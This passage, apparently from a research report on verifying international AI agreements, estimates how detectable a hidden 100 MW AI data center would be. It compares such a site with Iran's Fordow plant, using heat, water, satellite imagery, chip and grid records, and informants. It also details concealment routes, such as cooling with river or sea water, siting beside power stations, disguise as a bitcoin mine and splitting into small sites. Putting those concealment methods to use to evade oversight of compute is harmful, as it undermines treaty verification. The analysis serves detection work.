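where *ρ* is the density of air (1.2 kg per cubic meter), *c* is its heat capacity (about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree) and Δ*T* is how much the air warms up. If it warms by 15°C, removing 100 MW takes

100,000,000 / (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) ≈ 5,500 cubic meters a second.

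At 10 meters per second, this air needs an exhaust opening of 550 square meters, equivalent to a round shaft more than 26 meters across, and an intake of the same size. The exhaust opening would have about 190 times the area of the 2.9-square-meter shaft that would have ventilated Fordow's main hall. Removing the centrifuges' heat would take only 33 cubic meters of air a second, little more than the ventilation calculated for the hall anyway.

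The 15-degree assumption slightly favors the builder. Researchers at Arizona State University measured the air leaving the coolers of four data centers near Phoenix and found it 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than the surrounding air, according to Construction Dive. At those temperatures, removing the heat from 100 MW would take between 6,000 and 10,700 cubic meters of air a second. A builder could mix in more outside air to cool the exhaust and make it harder to detect, but the flow would grow in proportion. Exhaust only 3°C above the surroundings would need five times the flow in the example, and 2,750 square meters of openings at the same speed.

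The shafts don't have to be that big if water carries the heat out of the mountain. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so warming it by 10°C removes 100 MW with a flow of only 2.4 cubic meters a second, which a pipe 1 m wide can carry. Unless there is a river or sea nearby, cooling the water again requires a yard of coolers that blow the same enormous volume of air. An air-cooled chiller typically removes about 1 MW of heat, so the yard would need around 100 of them, about five times as many as analysts counted at Natanz in 2025. A few kilometers of buried pipe could put the yard far enough from the tunnels that analysts might not connect the two.

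Evaporation requires less equipment but a lot of water. A cooling tower lets some of its water evaporate, and each kilogram takes away about 2.4 million joules. Removing all the heat this way would take

100,000,000 / 2,400,000 ≈ 42 kg a second,

or 3,600 cubic meters a day. This is about as much as 18,000 people use at home, and the tower would need somewhat more in practice, because operators have to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind. The land around Qom is arid, so the water would have to come from large wells or a pipeline, or from 120 tanker trucks a day. Fordow's centrifuges would have needed 22 cubic meters a day, less than one truckload. Cooling towers also release moist air, which can form a visible plume in cold weather.

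Koopmanschap and Barten consider cooling equipment the main feature distinguishing data centers from other buildings. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have them, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A large group of cooling towers is therefore unusual beside a small building and would be even more unusual beside a tunnel entrance.

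A mountain can absorb some waste heat, but not nearly enough to cool a data center for long. Ten million cubic meters of rock, a cube about 215 m on a side, absorbs roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁴ joules when it warms by 10°C. The 100 MW cluster would produce that much heat in 25 days, while Fordow's centrifuges would take more than 11 years. In both cases, the tunnel walls would warm up much sooner than this, because heat spreads through rock by only a few meters a year. Still, the rock might have absorbed part of Fordow's waste heat for a while.

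### What thermal satellites measure

All warm surfaces emit infrared radiation. The power from each square meter is

*M* = *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴,

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *σ* is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and *ε* is the emissivity, which describes how well the material radiates. A perfect radiator emits 459 watts per square meter at 27°C and 558 at 42°C, or 22 percent more. Soil and concrete come close to this, but bare metal radiates poorly and can look cold in a thermal image when it is hot.

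A thermal satellite measures the temperature of surfaces, which only indirectly indicates how much heat a site gives off. It can detect grilles, fans and ducts warmed by exhaust air more easily than the air itself, which is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these satellites use. Clouds block the view entirely. Contrast is often best before dawn, when the ground has cooled but the machines are still running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for sites that stay within a narrow range of temperatures throughout the day, because a data center's chips and coolers run continuously.

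Resolution matters even more than in ordinary images, because each pixel averages everything inside it. If a vent is smaller than a pixel, the pixel warms by roughly

temperature rise at the vent × area of the vent / area of the pixel.

The American Landsat satellites measure surface temperature in pixels 100 m wide, and one of them passes over a given place every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026). The 550-square-meter vent from the example, 15°C warmer than its surroundings, would raise one pixel's reading by 0.8°C. An analyst could easily miss that on a hillside where sunny and shaded rocks differ by 10°C or more. A vent the size of Fordow's would add 0.004°C, too little to detect.

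The British company SatVu sells much sharper images. Those from its HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, have pixels 3.5 m wide, so the big vent would cover about 45 of them, each the full 15°C warmer than the ground. The small vent would warm a single pixel by 3.6°C. An analyst who knew where to look might notice that on a cool night, so Wood and colleagues' conclusion about infrared imaging is slightly out of date for a known site. A single warm pixel would still be nearly useless in a search, and a cap or a sideways outlet could hide it.

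HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared, at about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, while most satellites that measure ground and sea temperatures use longer wavelengths. A surface radiates most strongly at a wavelength of 2,898 / *T* micrometers, where *T* is its temperature in kelvins. That is 9.7 micrometers for the ground at 27°C and 3.7 for a turbine exhaust duct at 500°C. Generators at a hidden data center would therefore be especially bright in HotSat-2's images.

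The satellite is better suited to checking suspected sites than to finding new ones. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) lists a scene size of 16 square kilometers. Covering Iran would take about 100,000 scenes, but covering the area within 40 km of Qom would take only a little over 300.

### Tests on data centers and similar sites

The most relevant published test is SatVu's image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin miners run halls full of specialized computers around the clock, so their sites produce heat in much the same way as AI data centers. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct heat patterns in the image, and that SatVu said these showed which sections of the site were running. The image came from an earlier satellite, HotSat-1, whose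 camera later failed, according to Payload.

This is fairly good evidence that analysts can use thermal images to tell a running facility from an idle one. It is weaker evidence about hidden sites, because SatVu knew where the mine was and the mine's owner had not tried to conceal the cooling. SatVu also sells the images, and its promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" can't be right, because thick cloud blocks the infrared light its camera detects.

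Other tests have also used known sites. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 photographed activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment in which analysts and students combined thermal images with ordinary ones and confirmed that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operating. In both cases, satellite images helped establish whether a facility was running, which analysts would also want to know about a finished tunnel.

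In the spring of 2026, researchers led by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge estimated from satellite data that data centers had warmed the land around them by an average of 2°C, and sometimes by 9°C. Fortune (2026) reported that the effect extended about 6.2 miles (10 km) from each site. If waste heat were the cause, even coarse thermal images should reveal a hidden data center.

Waste heat is very unlikely to have caused the warming. Judge (2026) points out in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that the study's pixels were 500 m wide and that most of its sites used only about 10 to 20 MW. He argues that the concrete roofs and car parks alone could account for the warming, because they absorb more sunlight than the land they replace. A simple calculation supports him: 20 MW spread over a circle with a radius of 10 km comes to 0.06 watts per square meter,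 thousands of times less than sunlight. The researchers probably detected construction, and a warehouse of the same size might have produced a similar result.

Measurements on the ground are more convincing. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes the first study to record air temperatures both upwind and downwind of data centers. The four sites near Phoenix had capacities of 36 to 169 MW, according to Wiss' *Data Centers Are Raising Neighborhood Temperatures, New Research Shows* (2026), so a 100 MW cluster would be well within that range. The air was 1.3 to 4°F (0.7 to 2.2°C) warmer in neighborhoods a third of a mile away. Someone with a good thermometer might therefore notice an air-cooled cluster of that size from outside its fence, if they could get that close. A satellite could not measure this warming directly, because it was in the air.

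### Rivers, the sea and hot neighbors

A data center beside a large body of water doesn't need a yard of chillers. Once mixed in, 100 MW of heat would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic meters per second by only about 0.24°C. The water near the outlet pipe would be warmer, but the operator could spread the discharge over many small outlets on the riverbed.

Teague and colleagues worked through the case of a cluster on the seabed. The warming of the sea surface is roughly

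Δ*T* = *P* / (*C* × *v* × *w* × *d*),

where *C* is the heat capacity of a cubic meter of seawater (4 million joules per degree), *v* is the speed of the current, *w* is the width of the cluster across the current, and *d* is the depth of water through which the heat mixes. They took a load of 200 MW, a width of 100 m and a mixing depth of 10 m, and found that a current of 0.17 m per second would keep the warming to 0.3°C. Sea temperatures naturally vary by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. At the same speed, a 100 MW cluster would warm the water by only 0.15°C.

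Calm water is much less suitable. For 150 MW in a lake with almost no current, Teague and colleagues calculated a rise of 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes poorly with the water below. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW, gives off over a hundred times as much heat as the example cluster, and discharges it at the surface.

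Teague and colleagues doubt that HotSat-2 would help at sea, because it lacks the two longer wavelengths that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air. They are probably right about a faint warm patch spread over several hectares. The objection is weaker for a single outlet at the surface, where an analyst only has to see that some pixels are warmer than their neighbors.

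None of this would have been an option at Fordow, which is far from the sea and any large river. An operator who relied on a river or the sea would have to build near the water or pump it a long way. The need for water would narrow a search, since it rules out most mountains in a dry country.

A data center could hide its heat almost anywhere if it were built beside a larger source of heat. A gas-fired power station that produces 1,000 MW of electricity at 50 percent efficiency gives off another 1,000 MW as heat. A 100 MW cluster beside it would add a tenth to that heat, and the station's own output may vary by more than that between day and night. The cluster could also take its power directly from the station, without a new transmission line. Steelworks and refineries offer similar cover, but their heat comes from furnaces and flares, so a large new group of coolers might still look out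 of place in an ordinary photograph.

The builder could also pass the site off as something else that uses a lot of power, such as a bitcoin mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American count of 137 bitcoin mines, the largest of which use up to 500 MW. A thermal image might show that such a site was running, but probably not what kind of chips were inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that infrared images should help find hidden clusters, mainly in combination with inspections, but that sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden would probably be hard to find with the methods it lists.

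### Frontier clusters in 2026

The largest AI data centers now use well over 100 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the computers at one Google site in Nebraska draw 237 MW and have as much computing power as 199,000 H100s. Colossus is expected to have a capacity of about 300 MW, and Meta has announced a site, Hyperion, that is planned to reach 1,000 MW. All the quantities in the example grow in proportion to the load.

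| | Fordow's centrifuges | 100 MW cluster | Google Omaha | 1,000 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 0.6 MW | 100 MW | 237 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Floor for racks at 200 kW each | – | 1,500 m² | 3,600 m² | 15,000 m² |
| Gas, if generated on site | 150 m³ an hour | 25,000 m³ an hour | 59,000 m³ an hour | 250,000 m³ an hour |
| Air for cooling (15°C rise) | 33 m³ a second | 5,500 m³ a second | 13,000 m³ a second | 55,000 m³ a second |
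| Exhaust opening (10 m per second) | 3.3 m² | 550 m² | 1,300 m² | 5,500 m² |
| Water, if evaporated instead | 22 m³ a day | 3,600 m³ a day | 8,500 m³ a day | 36,000 m³ a day |

The figures for Omaha and the larger site are estimates of what each site would need if it used the methods in the example, not measurements of actual use. They cover only the computers' load, so pumps, fans and power losses would add perhaps 10 to 30 percent.

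The racks alone of a cluster of Omaha's size would not fit in Fordow's main hall, and those of a 1,000 MW site would need nearly five such halls. Only a cluster well below the size of the largest ones of 2026 would therefore require a similar amount of digging to Fordow. A government hiding a 1,000 MW site would have to excavate much more rock than Iran did and would need about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

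More efficient chips, however, would reduce the power a hidden cluster needs. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028, Omaha will have the computing power of 904,000 H100s while drawing 395 MW. That would raise its computing power per 100 MW from about 84,000 H100s to 229,000. At that efficiency, a hidden cluster could match Omaha's 2026 computing power on about 87 MW, still 145 times the load of Fordow's centrifuges.

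## Construction traces of data centers and the limits of finding a hidden one

Researchers have followed the construction of dozens of large AI data centers in satellite images, often in more detail than the public images of Fordow allow. The owners of nearly all these sites had announced them or applied for permits. The tracking is therefore good evidence of what a data center looks like from above, but much weaker evidence that an analyst would find one a government was hiding.

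### Two declared sites

In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a study of what electro-optical imagery, made from reflected visible and near-infrared light, shows about large data centers. It covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings and have no distinctive features. The author, a trained imagery analyst, listed the equipment visible in images with a resolution of about 50 cm.

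| Feature | Appearance from above | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building, often with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse looks similar, though it usually has trucks along its edges |
| Substation | A gray lot with transformers and metal frames | It may be indoors, or may serve a neighbor |
| Main generators | Gas turbines with round exhaust stacks | The power may come from a distant plant |
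| Backup generators | Rows of small rectangles without fans | They resemble containers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with large round fans | Air-cooled sites don't need them |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | The fans are clear only in images sharper than 30 cm |

The author then applied the list to two sites. The first is a 100 MW data center that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman, where the author could compare images with the company's announcements.

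| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | – | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
| 14–15 October 2024 | Work has begun, and the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and the start of a road |
| 3 April 2025 | – | Unfinished foundations |
| 21 April 2025 | The steel structures are complete, and the first phase is due in December 2026 | – |
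| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | – | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer |
| 22 August 2025 | – | Steel frames nearing completion, with bare foundations in the east |
| 13 November 2025 | – | Significant progress on the roof |

Khazna's claim about the steel was almost certainly wrong, unless the company meant something unusual by "steel structures", because the builders were still working on the foundations in late May. The April image alone would leave some doubt, since it was taken 18 days before the announcement.

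The first image matters most to someone searching for an unknown site. It shows construction yards more than five months before Khazna announced the project, but it also shows a housing development under construction nearby. An analyst could not have known from it that a data center was coming. The author could interpret the yards because Khazna had since revealed what they were for, much as Brannan could interpret the 2007 image of Fordow only after governments had exposed the plant.

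The second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was already running when a satellite photographed it on 19 October 2025. The author identified three substations, 12 gas turbines, rows of backup generators, cooling towers, and chillers. In July 2024, the local utility had published the capacity of two of the substations, 8 MW for one and a planned 150 MW for the other. The third covers about as much ground as the 150 MW substation, so the author estimated its capacity at about 150 MW too. The estimate matched the utility's May 2025 announcement that it expected to supply another 150 MW that fall.

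That inference was sound, but it depended on the utility's figure for the neighboring lot. The turbine count was simpler. xAI had approval for 15 permanent turbines by July 2025, so the 12 in the October image were within the limit, unlike the 35 that aerial photographs had shown that spring. In both cases, the images worked well for checking what a company or utility had already declared.

### From cooling fans to computing power

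Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the largest public database of AI data centers, and the Federation's author had worked on it. Its researchers estimate a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they count the units, measure the fans and look up how much heat similar products remove. The power that the computers draw is then

capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

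where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights. Multiplying the result by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others, gives the peak power of the whole facility.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. From these dimensions the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry counts three gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

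144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW,

which is within 1 percent of the estimate.

Most estimates are rougher than this. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where the researchers had another estimate to compare, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of it. They think four out of five of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They adjusted the model to fit some of the same data, so it may be somewhat less accurate at unfamiliar sites.

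Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, although a single data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

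Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, had argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. They said the number of chips, their type and the power they use are hard to determine from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, images of a roof cannot show the chips under it, but satellite images can still independently verify construction and visible equipment, and give a broad estimate of capacity.

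Epoch AI's results largely answer the objection about power, at least for sites with visible cooling. The objection about chips is stronger. The researchers often infer the chip type from a site's owner and opening date, assuming, for example, that a Google site opened in early 2026 holds Google's own chips. They couldn't do this for a secret site whose owner is unknown. An analyst who knew a hidden site's power but not whether its chips dated from 2026 or 2028 could be wrong about its computing power by a factor of nearly three, based on the projections for Omaha.

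### What the tracking record leaves out

The database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44 percent of that power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

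The 46 percent figure does not measure the chance of finding a secret data center. If there were 100 data centers of equal size, eight of them secret, and researchers found half of the other 92 but none of the eight, their coverage would still be 46 percent. The missing sites are also not necessarily hard to find, since the share found tripled in 13 months as the search widened. Epoch AI notes that many of them are probably smaller than 100 MW.

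The researchers mostly learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then look for them in satellite images. For example, they read in The New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon data center in Indiana. Outside analysts also found Fordow by starting from a tip, but they had no similar plant to compare it with. Comparison might not help with a government's secret data center either, because it might not resemble a commercial one.

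Epoch AI's researchers have also found sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. This is closer to finding a site without a tip, although a park that already attracts data centers is an obvious place to look.

Commercial developers can be secretive too. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, reports that they often work through obscure holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. But they mainly want to keep their plans from competitors and neighbors for a while, and they still have to obey the law. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the number of buildings. A closed country may publish no such records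 for a military data center.

Without such leads, the search is much harder. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, electro-optical images are poorly suited to finding data centers "from scratch" because even very large buildings may look too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic and write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. They base this on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

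Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. The test also used known data centers, so it shows that the program can recognize ordinary ones but gives little evidence that it can recognize disguised ones. If the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States alone, it would produce 59,000 false alarms.

### Data centers in mines and tunnels

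Some companies already run data centers underground. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, opened one in 2018 in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou province. The tunnels have more than 30,000 square meters of space, about nine times the floor area of Fordow's main hall. Lefdal Mine Datacenter in western Norway uses a former olivine mine beside a fjord and advertises 120,000 square meters. Cold water from the fjord cools its computers.

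From above, an analyst would see much less of either site than of Ajman. They would have no large hall to measure and no foundation on which to count the future rows of racks. They would see only the tunnel entrances, the roads to them, and any power and cooling equipment the owner has not put underground. At an old mine, even the spoil could be explained by earlier mining. Both companies publicize their sites, however, so nobody has had to find them.

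*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish data centers from other projects. Analysts had the same difficulty at Fordow, but the power and cooling of a 100 MW data center would give them more evidence once it was running.

Teague and colleagues think a government is more likely to hide computers underground or behind ordinary industry than under the sea. An undersea site would be most visible while ships were installing or repairing it. They estimate that only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and these normally carry transponders that broadcast their position. Excavators and concrete trucks are far more common and don't broadcast their positions, so foreign analysts looking for a site on land have no similarly small group of vehicles to track.

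### How far the Fordow comparison holds

Fordow may have begun as an ordinary military tunnel, and data centers can also take over existing sites. Colossus, for example, occupies a former appliance factory. Analysts watching such a site won't see land clearing and new foundations, which are among the clearest signs in satellite images. They can still look for new substations, generators and coolers outside the building, whereas most of the large additions at Fordow were inside the mountain. However, a factory that was modernizing might add some of the same equipment.

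Military land protects an enrichment plant or a data center from inspection, as it did at Qom before 2009, and makes construction there less surprising. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suspects that a huge military complex under construction near Beijing may conceal an AI data center as well as a command center. He found no public evidence of large-scale computing there and adds that a covert program would try to hide it, which is true but could be said of any large military building in China. A guess in 2006 that a defended tunnel near Qom was meant for centrifuges would have had about as much support, and would have been right only by luck.

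An ordinary factory could also hide a data center, but few use enough power to hide a large one. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a cluster of about 20,000 H100s that would draw 32 MW. He assumes that the extra load would go unnoticed only at a site that uses at least five times as much power as the cluster. About fifty industrial sites in the United States are that large, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, and all are in heavily documented industries such as refining, steel and chemicals.

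The number of innocent look-alikes grows very quickly as facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At 0.1 MW, about 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with the kind of air-conditioning found on many shops and offices. By comparison, Iran's military tunnels numbered in the hundreds, which was a manageable number to check.

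The greatest difference from Fordow may be construction speed. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Western agencies confidently identified Fordow six to seven years after digging began. If identifying a hidden data center took as long, it could have been running for more than four years before anyone was sure what it was.

The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the work at Fordow included a long pause and a data center in a new tunnel would take longer to build than one in a field. Analysts also get images much more often now. Still, Iran's slow pace gave the agencies time that they could not count on having with a data center.

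### Tracing the chips

The decisive evidence about Fordow came from informants, intercepted messages and information about equipment. For a data center, the comparable equipment is AI chips, and their trade may be easier to follow than the trade in centrifuge parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory used with them, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

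Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced to the companies that own them. The data attribute about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of small known owners and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

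This limit is very loose. A million H100s in one place would need about 1,500 MW, so their power and cooling would probably reveal them long before the chip records did. The records would be more useful for showing that some chips were missing, and roughly how many. Inspectors in Iran used uranium accounts in a similar way.

Chip records also become less informative if a country makes its own chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's Ascend chips and has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Foreign analysts have much less access to Chinese factories' sales records than to American companies' records.

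Data centers need specialized equipment besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining the public statements and private records of the companies that supply it. An order for a hundred large chillers with no known building to put them in would be a good lead. It would resemble the reports of cascade piping that persuaded American agencies about Fordow in 2009, except that chillers have many more innocent uses.

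### Electricity records

Parshall's study is the most detailed attempt to find hidden computers through the grid. It concerns a training run split among many small sites, which he calls islands. The smallest island has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kW including cooling, as much as 20 American households use. He uses this size because a draft treaty on AI would let owners keep up to 16 such chips without registering them.

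The easiest sign to check is the load factor, a customer's average load divided by its peak. It is about 0.5 for most businesses but close to 1 for computers training AI models. In a sample of 796 buildings with average loads above 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. An island with its own meter would therefore stand out, but one behind the meter of a large factory would not, because its load would be a small part of the total.

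Utilities can also detect power that no customer's meter records. They compare the electricity entering a branch of the network with what the meters on it add up to:

unexplained load = power entering the branch − sum of the customers' meters − normal losses.

The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, about 850 million kilowatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW, about as much as one of his islands. BC Hydro compared readings from around 9,000 devices and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

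This is better evidence than most of the satellite studies provide, because the growers were trying to hide. But they were private criminals, and the utility wanted to catch them. A government hiding its own site would not share such records with foreign agencies. Parshall mainly considers private developers evading a treaty that their own government enforces, and he leaves out off-grid power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power a large cluster without the grid.

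### Staff and whistleblowers

A data center also needs people who know what it is. Teague and colleagues recount that Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training a Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians can fix some faults remotely, but others require someone to reseat a connector or clean a fiber. A hidden cluster would therefore need technicians on site and a steady supply of spare parts, as well as researchers to run the training.

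Any of these people could become an informant, and so could the builders and suppliers. The verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include interviews, whistleblower protection, and monitoring of where AI researchers work. It would be suspicious if a group of well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, although they might be working on a legitimate military project. Smaller sites employ fewer people and so produce fewer leads.

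*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of human intelligence as high and estimates that it could be ready within a year. That may be true of setting up interviews and reporting channels, but recruiting a source inside a particular secret program can take far longer, and agencies can't plan on succeeding. Informants seem to have helped identify Fordow, but not the nuclear tunnel at Parchin.

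### Estimates of the chance of detection

Published estimates mostly concern how large a data center could be and still stay hidden, rather than how long it would take to find one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They think deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 such chips can't be ruled out, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Their judgment is based on public methods, and they note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

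In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes about the future of advanced AI, the United States and China agree to restrict AI development. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a reader quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent confidence interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments carry out their plans competently.

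The median estimate was that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could go missing, more than seven times the computing power of Google's Omaha site. A reply in the comments points out that this figure does not yet allow for detection. Even with the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, that much computing power would draw about 650 MW, and analysts could look for the power use and heat wherever the chips ran. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain, so the range is best taken as informed opinion.

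Parshall instead estimates how many inspections it would take to find at least one site of a hidden network with 95 percent probability. If the network has *k* sites scattered at random among the candidates and inspectors recognize any site they visit, the share of candidates they have to inspect is roughly

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site, inspectors would need to check 95 percent of the candidates if there is one such site, 26 percent if there are ten, and 3 percent if there are 100. Splitting up a cluster makes each part harder to see but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Parshall concludes that in many scenarios the work would be comparable to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the US government carries out each year. This assumes inspectors can enter the buildings they choose, which they could not do in Iran before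 2009.

He also sets a deadline for discovery, based on the longest training run worth starting. A developer who waits can use better chips, better methods and more money, so a run that lasts too long will be overtaken by one that starts later. The limit in years is

*T* = 1 / (*g*<sub>H</sub> + *g*<sub>S</sub> + *g*<sub>I</sub>),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, of the efficiency of training methods and of spending. Under a strict treaty, Parshall takes these as 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, which gives

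*T* = 1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years.

Inspectors would thus have about two years from the start of training, plus any warning from the construction. Parshall estimates that without a treaty, hardware performance would grow 37 percent a year and training methods would become three times as efficient each year. Those two rates alone would reduce the two years to about eight and a half months.
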